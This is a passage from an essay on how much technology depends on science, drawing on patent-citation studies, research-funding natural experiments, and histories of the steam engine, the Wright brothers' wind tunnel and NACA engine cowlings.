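Arts and Melluso compared words to find research that patents used but did not cite. They collected about 27 million phrases from scientific papers, such as "monoclonal antibody", and recorded where each first appeared. Then they searched the full text of 7.7 million US patents for them. They found 180,943 cases in which an inventor's patent used an idea from a paper that the same inventor had helped to write. The inventors certainly knew about these papers, but their patents cited them only 36% of the time. For example, the discoverers of adiponectin, a hormone made by fat tissue, did not cite their own paper in their first patent on it.

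By this measure almost every patented invention depends on science, since 96% of patents contain at least one phrase that first appeared in a paper. I doubt that we can learn much from this figure. A patent for a polypropylene garden chair would count as depending on science, because chemists wrote about polypropylene before any inventor patented a use for it. The ages of the phrases are more informative. The scientific ideas that patents reuse are 46 years old on average, while the papers they cite average ten years old. Patents almost never cite a source more than 25 years old. Citations therefore understate both the importance of science to inventions and the time it takes to be used in them.

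Citation habits have also changed. Arora and colleagues report that, among listed US companies, the share of patents citing at least one publication other than a patent rose from 19.4% in 1980 to 41.6% in 2019. Among patents with such citations, the average number rose from 2.4 to 14.8 over the same period. Inventions may well have become more scientific, but surely not six times more, so lawyers and search engines probably account for much of this increase. *Discoverability matters* (2026) points out that a citation count can't distinguish a paper that shaped the invention from one that somebody merely selected, so counting can't show how much more scientific inventions have become.

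Some innovations are never patented. A company may prefer to keep a recipe secret, and a foreman who finds a better order in which to tighten bolts will not usually seek a patent. Tinkering mostly produces small improvements of this kind, so patents probably make technology look closer to science than it is.

Finally, the paths trace only how patents draw on papers, not how science draws on technology. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026) notes that papers rarely cite patents, and earlier work found that when they do, it is often once, near the beginning, as background. But of the phrases that Arts and Melluso found in both papers and patents, 43% appeared in a patent first. One was interleukin-7, an immune-system protein that the biotechnology company Immunex described in a 1988 patent application and that 997 scientific papers later mentioned. The 43%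 is somewhat too high, because the comparison dates patents from filing but papers from publication, which may be many months after the scientists wrote them. Even so, a lot of new vocabulary seems to reach science from industry.

### What is left of the weak-link claim

This evidence weighs strongly against the claim in its strongest form, that technology depends little on science. Citations connect more than half of patents to research, even though they miss many cases where an invention drew on it, and the patents closest to research tend to be more valuable. The claim is weakest in fields such as AI and biotechnology, where inventors routinely cite papers.

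The milder claim that technology depends on science slowly and indirectly fits the data quite well. Almost four in five of the patents connected to research are linked to it only through other patents. The delay between research and patent is about seven years for a direct citation and much longer for old ideas that nobody cites.

Science-based patents are worth more on average, but the difference is too small to greatly affect estimates of how much technology owes to recent research. Arora and his co-authors classed 24% of the patents they studied as science-based, meaning that these cited at least one paper and were not among those with the fewest such citations in their field. They estimate that these patents account for about 31% of the total value. More than two-thirds of the value therefore lies in patents that cite little or no research, although some of those will have used science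 without citing it.

Patent citations can't show whether science or invention usually comes first, because a patent can cite only older documents. If an inventor builds a working device and a physicist explains it 20 years later, the patent can't cite the explanation, so the invention will look unrelated to science.

Patent citations also can't show whether research causes innovation. A patent may cite a paper that the inventor could easily have done without, or fail to cite one that made the invention possible. To estimate what more research would have produced, economists need cases in which research funding rose or fell for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was.

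## Does more public research lead to more inventions?

Several studies have found that more public research leads to more inventions and eventually to higher productivity, though the full effect often takes a decade or more. The evidence is better for public research as a whole than for basic research alone.

### Why correlation can't settle the question

Research funding and invention often rise together, but this doesn't show that the funding caused the inventions. For example, the success of Gleevec, a leukaemia drug approved in 2001, may have made both the US government and drug companies keener to study how cells signal to each other. If patents on cell signalling then increased, some of them would have appeared without any public money.

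Comparisons between scientists have the same weakness. Those who cite the best recent research tend to write more influential papers. But an article on the economics site VoxEU points out that highly productive scientists may mostly cite each other, as the quantum physicists of the 1920s and 1930s did. Such scientists might have done just as well without the citations.

Public money can also add nothing, even when companies use the research it pays for. If a company would have done the same work at its own expense, the government has only saved it some money. Economists call this crowding out.

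The ideal test would be to hand out research grants by lottery and wait 20 years. Governments rarely do this, so economists rely on natural experiments, in which a rule, an accident or a political event changes one group's funding but not another's, for reasons unrelated to either group's prospects.

### Grants near the cutoff

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds more research than any other organisation, and most of its money goes to basic research. Committees organised by scientific topic score and rank applications. Institutes organised by disease then fund them in order of rank until the money runs out. An application ranked fifth among strong applications therefore has the same priority as one ranked fifth among weak ones, and whether an application near the cutoff is funded depends partly on luck.

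*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used this quirk as a natural experiment. It gives the example of two areas of cancer research, cell signalling and tumour physiology. Each has five $2 million applications close to the cutoff, with the same average score and rank. If funding near the cutoff were random, each area would get $5 million on average. The cancer institute funds two applications in cell signalling and three in tumour physiology, so the first area gets $1 million less than expected and the second gets $1 million more. The economists calculated these windfalls for thousands of research areas between 1980 and 2005, and checked whether areas with larger windfalls led to more patents by 2012.

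An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies, or one for every two to three grants. This count included every company patent that cited research similar to the NIH's, whether or not it cited NIH-funded work. If public money had just replaced company money, the total would not have risen.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 5.3 patents. A simpler method, which compared changes in funding within research areas and ignored the cutoff, gave a much more precise estimate of 3.2 patents but is more vulnerable to the Gleevec problem. Since the two methods have different weaknesses and produce similar estimates, the effect is probably real.

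About half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. For instance, a cancer institute might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps people working on tissue regeneration. An evaluation that counted only new cancer patents would miss that benefit.

Most patents never lead to a medicine. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug. Still, Azoulay and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each dollar of NIH funding led to $2.34 in drug sales. Sales are a poor measure of the benefit because companies also pay for trials and manufacturing, and because a good drug may be worth far more to patients than its price.

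In 2025 three of these economists and Matthew Clancy studied a much larger change, the 40% cut to the NIH budget that the Trump administration had proposed. As Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, they used old review scores to identify the grants such a cut would have eliminated between 1980 and 2007. They then looked for links between these grants and 557 drugs approved from 2000 to 2023.

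The most publicized result was that 51.4% of the drugs had a patent citing at least one paper from the threatened grants. This figure mostly reflects how often drug patents cite NIH research of any kind, so it doesn't show that half of modern drugs depended on those grants. According to MIT News, in *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, 59.4% of the drugs had a patent citing at least one NIH-funded paper, so nearly nine in ten of those also cited a threatened one. We would expect this even if the citations were scattered at random. If each NIH paper has a 40% chance of coming from a threatened grant, a drug whose patents cite four NIH papers has a chance of 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of citing at least one threatened paper.

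Stricter measures give much smaller numbers. For 65 drugs, or 11.7%, at least a quarter of the citations went to research from threatened grants. Only 14 drugs, or 2.5%, had patents that directly acknowledged support from such a grant. Even these figures don't show how many drugs would have been lost with a smaller NIH, because the cut never happened. Some scientists would have found other money, and other laboratories would have made some of the same discoveries. But the count also leaves out research that influenced a drug through a longer chain of papers, and the lost work of scientists who would have given up their careers. The study shows that a large cut would have affected the research behind many drugs, but the cutoff experiment is better evidence that funding causes inventions.

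### Government budgets and productivity

The NIH may not be typical. *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* (Clancy) raises this concern about all studies of single programmes. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) avoids the problem by studying the five agencies that account for around 90% of US federal spending on research and development (R&D), including the space agency NASA and the Department of Defense.

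They identified 257 large changes in these agencies' budgets between 1947 and 2019 and read speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress made each one. They excluded 46 changes that were responses to the state of the economy, such as the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus package. Congress made most of the others for reasons like beating the Soviet Union to the moon or reducing deaths from cancer. Because Congress may have spent more when technology already looked promising, they also adjusted for earlier productivity growth and the share prices of high-tech companies, among other things.

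The study's main outcome was total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amount of labour and capital can't explain. Economists often use it as a rough measure of technology. Productivity did not change noticeably for several years after an increase in nondefence research budgets. It then rose slowly, and the gain was statistically clear 8 to 15 years after the increase. A budget change that raised the government's research capital (its accumulated research spending, minus depreciation) by 1% eventually raised productivity by about 0.2%.

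That is a very large effect. Some of the productivity gain came from roads, schools and other public works that also expanded after the budget increases. After removing their contribution, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1% increase in government research capital directly raises productivity by around 0.11%. Government research capital has averaged about 6.6% of GDP, so 1% of it is worth about 0.066% of a year's output. Dividing 0.11 by 0.066 gives a return of about 170% a year, in the middle of their range of 140% to 210%. Mansfield estimated a return of 28% for academic research.

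The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The data cover 74 years, which is fewer than five separate 15-year periods, and a few episodes such as the space race account for much of the variation in budgets. When the two economists left NASA out, the estimated rise in productivity was similar but considerably less certain. They also acknowledge that standard methods tend to understate the uncertainty in forecasts this long.

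Defence research produced no lasting gain in productivity within 15 years. Secrecy is one likely reason, since companies can't build on results they aren't allowed to see. Another is that the defence money went mostly to development, while up to 32 cents of each additional nondefence dollar went to basic research and up to 20 cents to applied research. This is weak evidence that basic research benefits the rest of the economy more than development does. Defence and nondefence spending differ in many other ways, and the study includes no case where only the basic research budget changed.

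*The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 69 foreign economies and found that their productivity also rose after increases in American research budgets, peaking after about 12 years. The gains were largest in countries that did little research of their own, perhaps because they import American machinery, medicines and software. The paper estimates that the United States captures only about half of the benefit of its nondefence research. This supports Stokes's point that a country can prosper by using science that another country has paid for.

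### Papers or people?

The First World War provided a natural experiment on access to research, rather than funding. The war cut scientists off from colleagues and journals on the other side, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted scientists from Germany and its allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, compares scientists who lost their main sources because they had relied on the best foreign research with scientists who lived through the same war but had relied on the best research from their own country.

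After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals, did less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific words that later appeared in patents. The losses were twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. So scientists seem to depend heavily on access to a small amount of excellent work. The evidence about technology is less direct. Fewer new words in patents doesn't necessarily mean fewer inventions, because inventors may have solved the same problems in other ways.

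Companies respond differently to public research. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) studies listed American companies, using changes in federal research budgets that affected some companies' fields more than others. For example, if Congress gives more money to the Department of Energy, a battery maker will probably gain more relevant university research than a drug company. The study looks separately at papers, university inventions and newly trained scientists.

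Companies innovated more when universities trained more scientists in relevant fields. When universities produced more inventions, companies did less research of their own and patented less, perhaps because start-ups were using the university inventions to compete with them. New papers by themselves had little or no effect. The economist Alex Tabarrok compares this to publishing recipes in *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024), on the blog Marginal Revolution. The chef Thomas Keller published the recipes of his famous restaurant, the French Laundry, without going out of business, because knowing a recipe isn't enough without the cook.

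Papers can still matter to invention. The journal version of the study, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, limits the result to the direct response at about the same time, and companies usually file patents years after the papers they cite. It also reports stronger responses to papers in the life sciences and among companies near the technological frontier. The result covers only established companies, so it would not count a start-up built around a published discovery.

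The NIH study's results go against Arora's average. Most of the additional patents it found cited NIH-funded papers directly, though some companies may have learned of those papers by hiring the people who wrote them. Trained people therefore seem to be an important route from public research to invention, but papers probably matter too in biomedicine.

None of these studies tests the common claim that public research pays off most in biomedicine, because none compares a dollar spent on medicine with a dollar spent elsewhere. Mansfield's survey and Arora's results do suggest that drug companies use academic research more directly than most, but Fieldhouse and Mertens found similar productivity gains when they looked at NASA's budget alone. Biomedicine certainly has better data, because its grants, papers, patents and drugs are unusually easy to connect.

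### The case against public funding

The science writer Matt Ridley would not expect any of these benefits. In his 2015 Wall Street Journal essay *The Myth of Basic Science*, he argued that technology evolves by its own process, which governments can neither stop nor speed up much. He drew on Terence Kealey, a biochemist turned economist, who thinks companies would pay for the science they need if governments did not. In their view, public funding mostly crowds out private funding.

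Kealey and Ridley also think that technology feeds science more than science feeds technology. One of Kealey's examples is Portuguese navigation in the fifteenth century. He argues that sailors made the advances by trial and error, and that the needs of explorers drove the scientists. The traditional story instead credits Prince Henry the Navigator's investment in mapmaking and navigation with the discoveries and trade that followed. Ridley adds that thermodynamics owed almost everything to the steam engine and contributed almost nothing to it.

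As economic evidence, Ridley cites a 2003 OECD study which found that privately funded research raised growth in rich countries but publicly funded research did not. The economist Peter Klein, who sympathised with Ridley's argument, complained in *Science, Technology, and Public Funding* (2015) that arguments for public science funding are usually not very scientific, which was a fairer complaint then than it is now.

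The newer studies contradict the claim that governments can't speed technology up. They also contradict the claim that public money mostly replaces private money, at least for the changes in funding they examined. NIH windfalls raised the total number of company patents, and Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private research spending rose slightly after increases in nondefence budgets. The newer results may also help to explain the OECD's, because a comparison that mixes defence with other public research, or that allows too little time, could easily show no effect.

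Arora's study partly supports the sceptics, since university inventions displaced research in established companies. But the economy does not necessarily lose anything when a start-up, rather than a large company, develops an invention.

These studies can't settle other parts of the sceptical case, such as whether the steam engine came before its theory, how much technology comes from tinkering that nobody patents, or what would happen without any public science. Ridley notes that Britain and the United States contributed a great deal to science in the nineteenth century with very little government money. Every funding study described here concerns an increase or decrease in a system where the government already pays for a lot of research. Companies might have built large basic research laboratories if governments had never funded research, and the effects of a $10 million windfall for one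 area of cancer research can't show whether they would have.

Still, the studies give a reason to doubt that companies would fund enough research. If half of the patents from a grant concern a different disease, and half of the economic benefit goes abroad, a company that paid for the research would struggle to profit from most of its results. Kealey could answer that knowledge is harder to copy than this suggests, because much of it stays in the heads of the people who produced it. Arora's findings partly support him. But scientists change jobs, and a company that trains them may end up paying for its competitors' research.

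### How long the effects take

The budget study shows the delays most clearly. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured the effects in the United States after increases in nondefence research budgets. De Souza and colleagues measured the effect in other countries after increases in American defence and nondefence research budgets combined.

| Outcome | Years after the budget increase |
|---|---|
| More people working in research | about 3 to 8 |
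| More new books about technology | 3 to 8 |
| More patents, weighted by economic value | 7 to 13 |
| More new PhDs in science and engineering | from 7 or 8 |
| Higher productivity in the United States | 8 to 15 |
| Higher productivity abroad (defence and nondefence budgets combined) | peak at about 12 |

Part of this delay comes from the time it takes to spend the money and train researchers, rather than from turning science into technology. After Congress approves an increase, research spending barely changes for about a year and a half and peaks after about six years. Doctoral students then need years to finish their training. The delay between doing research and benefiting from it is therefore several years shorter than it appears from the table.

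The share of grants that produce research later cited in a patent also varies by field and over time. About 15 years after funding, more than 60% of grants from the NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases had produced such research, compared with 20% of grants from its mental health institute. Among all NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985, 20% had done so within ten years. For grants from the early 1990s, the figure was on course to reach almost 40%. Azoulay and colleagues don't know whether companies had become quicker to use research or had begun to patent discoveries at an earlier stage.

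Some projects produce results after three years and others after 20, so even a sudden increase in funding raises productivity gradually. But a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in particular technologies. If one grant in several thousand leads to a device ten times better than anything before it, the device's users will notice long before the effect appears in national productivity figures.

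## What can trial and error achieve without a theory, and when is theory needed?

Trial and error can greatly improve a technology without a theory. Engineers raised the efficiency of the steam engine about tenfold before physicists had settled the laws that govern it. But inventors need to be able to run many trials and learn something from each one. When the parts of a device interact strongly, there may be too many possible designs to test more than a tiny fraction of them, and a theory that rules most of them out becomes very valuable.

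### Invention as search

Economists often treat invention as a search among combinations of parts. Suppose an inventor designing a pump has 20 choices to make, each with two options, such as a leather or brass valve and a long or short stroke. She can measure each pump's performance exactly.

If the choices don't interact, the best valve doesn't depend on the stroke. She can find the best design in 21 trials by building one pump, then changing one choice in each of 20 further trials and keeping every change that helps. If every choice interacts with every other, the best valve depends on the other 19 choices, and she has to try all 2²⁰ designs to be sure of finding the best one. A theory that settles 15 of the choices would leave her only 2⁵ designs to try.

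| How the 20 choices interact | Trials | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 21 | 3 weeks |
| Only within five separate groups of four | 76 | 11 weeks |
| All with one another | 1,048,576 | about 2,900 years |
| All with one another, but a theory settles 15 | 32 | about a month |

In the second row, each of the five groups has 16 combinations. The first pump tests one combination from every group, which leaves 15 in each, so she needs 1 + 5 × 15 = 76 trials. Dividing a product into separate modules can therefore save nearly as much work as a good theory.

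A million trials is the worst case, because an inventor usually wants a better pump, not the best one. She can start from a pump that works and keep any change that improves it. But she may get stuck if two changes only help when made together. For example, high-pressure steam and a stronger boiler together make a better steam engine, but an engineer who tried each separately would reject both. High-pressure steam is dangerous in a weak boiler, and a strong boiler wastes money if the steam is at low pressure. Relying on theory is also risky, because if the theory is wrong about even one of the 15 choices, the best pump is not among the 32 she tries.

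Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, used this picture of invention to work out when science helps. They argued that science helps inventors find useful combinations more directly and avoid fruitless ones, and gives them a reason to keep going after failures. These benefits should be greatest when the components are highly coupled, meaning that the performance of each depends strongly on the others. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* contrasts a coffeemaker, whose heating element has little effect on its other parts, with a semiconductor, where an impurity of ten parts in a billion can change silicon's resistance more than 10,000-fold.

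To test the idea, Fleming and Sorenson measured coupling using the subclasses in which the US patent office files inventions. If a subclass has appeared in 100 earlier patents alongside 80 different subclasses, its technology seems easy to combine with others, but if it has appeared alongside only five, it seems hard to combine. A patent made up of hard-to-combine subclasses counts as highly coupled.

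The study covered 16,822 US patents granted in May and June 1990, of which 2,919 cited scientific publications. According to *Science Quality and the Value of Inventions* (2019), scientific references raised a patent's later citations with an elasticity of about 10%. If elasticity has its usual meaning here, a patent with twice as many scientific references would get about 7% more citations. The average effect is small, but science helped most where the components were highly coupled, as the model predicts.

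Later research supports this. According to Ke and colleagues, Arts and Fleming found in 2018 that inventors who explored unfamiliar technology were less likely to produce a breakthrough, but that relying on science reduced this disadvantage. Clancy, in *Science as a map of unfamiliar terrain*, takes several such results to mean that science gives inventors an imperfect guide to unexplored technology.

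All these studies rely on citation counts and share their weaknesses. The measure of coupling is also rather indirect, since two technologies may rarely appear together because nobody has tried to combine them. Still, the model could explain why most patents cite no science while a minority seem to benefit from it. It also matters for forecasting if, as MIT Sloan Management Review says, coupled designs are riskier than modular ones but more likely to lead to breakthroughs. Unaided trial and error would then be least effective for the kind of invention most likely to produce a breakthrough.

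### Working without knowing why

The economic historian Joel Mokyr divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, about how nature works, and prescriptive knowledge, about how to use techniques, according to *The New Knowledge Economy*, a review of his book *The Gifts of Athena* in Issues in Science and Technology. A bread recipe is prescriptive, while the fact that yeast gives off gas is propositional. Mokyr calls what people know about why a technique works its epistemic base. A technique can work on a very narrow base, perhaps just the observation that it works, but improvement then tends to stall because nobody knows which changes are worth trying.

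Canning, for example, was developed before anyone knew why it worked. In 1810 the French confectioner Nicolas Appert published a method of preserving food by sealing it in jars and heating them in boiling water, about half a century before Louis Pasteur showed that microbes cause food to spoil. The chemist Joseph Gay-Lussac thought the method worked by removing oxygen. Manufacturers could follow Appert's recipe, but they had little idea what to do when it failed. In 1852 British naval inspectors condemned most of the tins of meat they opened from one supplier, which had been using larger tins. The heat had probably not reached the middle.

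A canner who thinks oxygen makes food rot will try to improve the seal, while one who thinks microbes are responsible will measure the temperature in the middle of the can. In the 1890s Samuel Prescott and William Underwood, working at MIT, identified bacteria that could survive the usual cooking and measured how long heat took to penetrate a can. Canners could then choose a safe cooking time for a new size of can without waiting to see whether the food spoiled.

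But a narrow base doesn't always stop improvement. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* points out that people improved ships for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Ships improved very slowly, but steam engines improved quickly, which makes them a harder case for Mokyr.

### Steam power before thermodynamics

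In 1698 the English engineer Thomas Savery patented a steam pump with no piston. He filled a vessel with steam and poured cold water over the outside. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed water up a pipe into the vessel. This can't lift water more than about 34 feet, so Savery used pressurised steam to force it higher, but the boilers of the time couldn't safely hold enough pressure to drain a deep mine.

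By 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, had a much more practical engine running. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. The piston pulled one end of a beam, and the other end worked the pump. Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who knew the early engines, wrote that Newcomen had discovered the jet by accident, when cold water leaked into the cylinder through a flaw in the metal.

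Newcomen had no theory of heat, but some of the science behind his engine was already known. In the 1640s and 1650s, Evangelista Torricelli and Otto von Guericke had shown that the atmosphere has weight and can exert great force. In 1690, Denis Papin had described a small cylinder in which condensing steam drew down a piston. Historians don't know how much of this Newcomen knew.

Engineers compared engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot with a bushel of coal. A bushel weighed 84 to 94 pounds and gave off roughly a billion foot-pounds of heat when burned. An engine with a duty of 10 million was therefore about 1% efficient.

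| Date | Engine | Duty | Approximate efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Typical Newcomen engines | 5.6 million | 0.6% |
| 1772 | Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine | 9.5 million | 1% |
| late 1770s | Watt's engine | 21.6 million | 2% |
| 1820 | Average engine in Cornwall | 28 million | 3% |
| 1839 | Average engine in Cornwall | 54 million | 5% |

John Smeaton, a civil engineer, nearly doubled the work Newcomen's engine did per unit of coal without any new principle. He built a small experimental engine and changed one thing at a time.

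In the winter of 1763–64, James Watt, who made instruments for the University of Glasgow, was repairing a model of a Newcomen engine. He wondered why it used so much steam, and measured that each stroke took enough to fill the cylinder several times over. Most of the steam went into reheating metal that the jet of water had just cooled. It also surprised him that steam could bring about six times its own weight of cold water to the boil. His friend Joseph Black, a chemist at the university, had already discovered the reason. Steam condenses without changing temperature, but as it does so it releases a large amount of heat, which Black called latent heat.

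In 1765 Watt realised that he could condense the steam in a separate vessel and keep the cylinder hot. His first commercial engines started work in 1776, after the ironmaster John Wilkinson had built a machine that could bore a large cylinder accurately enough.

Watt therefore used science, though less than the story of his friendship with Black might suggest. He later denied that the theory of latent heat had given him the idea of a separate condenser, but he credited Black with teaching him useful facts and showing him how to reason and experiment. His account seems plausible, because an engineer could see that cooling and reheating a cylinder wastes fuel without knowing about latent heat. Watt learned from his measurements how large the waste was, and therefore which of the engine's many faults was worth fixing first.

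After Watt's patent expired in 1800, engineers in Cornwall, including Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf, turned to higher-pressure steam. Coal was expensive there, and from 1811 mine managers paid for a monthly report that listed each engine's duty (the work it did per bushel of coal) and details of its design. Any engineer could see which engines performed well and copy them. Between 1820 and 1839 the average duty almost doubled.

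The French engineer Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. He wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work that heat could do, and whether some other substance might do better than steam. He concluded that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. Physicists later expressed it as

maximum efficiency = 1 − T꜀/Tₕ

where Tₕ is the temperature of the hot steam and T꜀ that of the condenser, both in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), the limit is 16%. With steam at 180°C (453 K), which requires about ten times atmospheric pressure, the limit is 31%.

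This result would have saved inventors a lot of effort, because it showed that an engine running on alcohol or air could not beat the limit for steam at the same temperatures, and that hotter steam offered more room for improvement. It also gave engineers a maximum efficiency to compare their engines against. Before Carnot, nobody could tell whether an engine with 3% efficiency was nearly perfect or still very poor.

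But few engineers read Carnot's book, and those in Cornwall had already found out for themselves that high-pressure steam saved coal. Physicists didn't reconcile Carnot's result with the conservation of energy until around 1850. So Ridley was roughly right that thermodynamics contributed almost nothing to the steam engine, at least in the engine's first 150 years. Quanta Magazine also calls thermodynamics perhaps the best example of a grand theory emerging from practical work, and reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI research is now at a similar stage.

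Thermodynamics did much more for later engines. Rudolf Diesel had studied it in Munich, and in 1893 he published a design for an engine meant to come close to Carnot's limit. The design proved unworkable, and Diesel spent four years modifying it in tests. Even so, his 1897 engine converted about 26% of its fuel's heat into work, far more than the steam engines of the day.

### What the Wright brothers borrowed and what they measured

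Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Ohio, began with what other people had published. In 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in Washington for reading material on flight. The brothers took from this literature a formula for lift:

L = k × S × V² × C

L is the lift in pounds, S is the area of the wing in square feet, and V is the speed of the air in miles per hour. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. The usual value of k, 0.005, dated from Smeaton's time. The brothers took C from a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot who had died in a crash in 1896. They adapted the structure of their gliders, two wings braced with struts and wires, from the engineer Octave Chanute.

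Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced far less lift than the formula predicted, and the 1901 glider produced only about a third. The value of k was partly to blame. For a wing of 300 square feet in a 20-mile-an-hour wind, with C at 0.5, the formula gives 300 pounds of lift if k is 0.005, but only 198 pounds if k is 0.0033. The 1901 glider weighed about 240 pounds with its pilot, so an error of this size could determine whether it flew.

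In the autumn of 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel from a six-foot wooden box and a fan. They made the measuring balances from hacksaw blades and bicycle-spoke wire. In about two months they quickly tested as many as 200 miniature wings and measured 38 of them in detail. One balance compared a wing's lift directly with the force of the same wind on flat plates, so they could find C without knowing k.

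Lilienthal's table was fairly accurate for the wing shape he had used. The brothers used measurements from their gliders to work out that k was about 0.0033, so the old value had overstated lift by about 50%. Much of the remaining shortfall came from their wings, which were too short and broad. Their 1902 glider had wings about six times as long as they were wide, instead of three times, and it flew much as they had calculated.

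The tunnel did not help with control. The brothers had already used a kite in 1899 to test their idea of twisting the wings to keep an aircraft level. But when the 1902 glider turned, it sometimes slid sideways and spun into the sand. They solved this by replacing the fixed tail with a movable rudder, and then made hundreds of practice glides.

The brothers had hoped to borrow a propeller theory from shipbuilders but found none they could use. They treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and calculated its shape from their wind-tunnel data. Modern tests suggest that it turned about three-quarters of the engine's power into thrust. An engine of about 12 horsepower was therefore enough to get them into the air on 17 December 1903.

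The Wrights' trial and error involved a great deal of calculation. They had a formula that related lift to speed and wing area, so they knew what to measure, but they couldn't explain why a curved wing produces the lift it does. According to Flying magazine, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester had already outlined an explanation in the 1890s, when he proposed that the flow past a wing could be treated as a circular motion added to a straight one. Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowsky in Russia developed the mathematics between 1902 and 1910. In 1918 Ludwig Prandtl published a theory that let designers calculate the advantage of long, narrow wings, which the Wrights had measured 17 years earlier.

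The lack of theory did hold designers back. Air flows differently over a tiny wing in a slow wind than over a full-sized one, so tests in small wind tunnels make thin wings look better than they are. Many designers kept to thin wings until the First World War, when German engineers showed that thick wings could be stronger and lift very well.

### Parameter variation

Smeaton and the Wrights both used a method that the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti called parameter variation, in which an engineer repeatedly tests a device while systematically changing its dimensions or operating conditions. Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* traces the method back to Greek military engineers, who used it to find the best proportions for catapults. It suits problems that nobody fully understands, because the engineer can record the effects of each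 change without first explaining them.

Vincenti's main example was a series of propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley began at Stanford University during the First World War. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the first 48 models, each three feet across. The two engineers chose three values for the pitch, the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it were cutting through something solid. They also chose two ways of varying the pitch along the blade, two blade widths, two outlines and two cross-sections. The 48 models covered every combination (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Changing one feature at a time would have taken only seven models, but it would not have shown whether, say, the best width depended on the pitch.

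Some theory kept the number of tests manageable. A propeller's performance also depends on its diameter D, its rate of rotation N and the aircraft's speed V. Testing every combination of ten values of each would take 1,000 runs for every blade shape. But the theory of similitude, which relates models to full-sized machines, implied that results expressed in the right units should depend only on V/ND, so ten runs per shape would be enough. Durand checked this with four propellers of nearly identical shape, between 30 and 48 inches across, and their results agreed closely.

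Similitude allowed engineers to use small models without explaining why one blade was better than another. They could try to calculate a blade's performance by treating it as a row of small wings, much as the Wrights had, but the calculation needed several corrections. Durand and Lesley (1925) wrote that no generally accepted theory was comprehensive enough to supply them, so designers used measurements from model tests instead. Because wind tunnel results might still be misleading, Durand and Lesley also tested five full-sized propellers in flight, as they report in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*.

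Fred Weick, an engineer at the US government's National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), learned the method from the Stanford tests. Aircraft engines of the 1920s usually had cylinders that stuck out into the wind, which cooled them but caused a lot of drag. In 1926 somebody at a NACA conference asked how far a metal cover, or cowling, could extend over the cylinders without overheating them. Weick's team tested ten designs, from no cover to one that enclosed the whole engine. Nobody expected the full enclosure to be useful. After the team adjusted its openings and added plates to guide the air, the engine stayed cool, and the cover reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional one. The new cover raised the top speed of one military aircraft from 118 to 137 miles per hour.

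The cover was then tried on a three-engined Fokker. It helped the engine in the nose but made no difference on the two under the wings, because the engine housings interacted with the wing. Weick's team tried 21 engine positions and found that the engine should be directly in line with the wing, where designers of airliners such as the Douglas DC-3 later put it.

Parameter variation had worked extremely well so far. But when NACA's engineers tried to refine the cowling from 1931, their measurements contradicted one another, and by 1934 they were stuck. The physicist Theodore Theodorsen suspected that the blunt rear end of the engine housing was distorting the results. His team kept testing different shapes, but also measured the air pressure inside and outside the cowling to find out how the air was moving. They found that the early cowlings had cooled the engine by letting far too much air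 through. The redesigned cowlings had much lower total drag, and an engine with a proper cowling could run even cooler than a bare one.

As Mokyr would expect, the engineers made a large gain on a narrow epistemic base and then ran out of ideas about what to change. Hansen thinks they might have stayed stuck indefinitely without Theodorsen or someone with similar mathematical ability. He may be right about NACA, but he also notes that engineers in the aircraft industry had reached some of the same conclusions on their own.

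Theories need testing too, because one that leaves out an important effect can lead engineers to choose the worse design. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, recalls his work on supersonic wings in the late 1940s. A new theory, which ignored friction, predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part was nearer the front. His team tested two wings, and the one with its thickest part forward had more drag. To see where friction was high, the team coated the wings with a liquid that dries faster where the air is turbulent. Smooth flow covered about three-quarters of the wing that was thickest in the middle, but only a quarter of the wing that was thickest nearer the front. Moving the thickest part forward had reduced the drag that the theory accounted for, but it had increased the drag from friction by more.

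### When tinkering works

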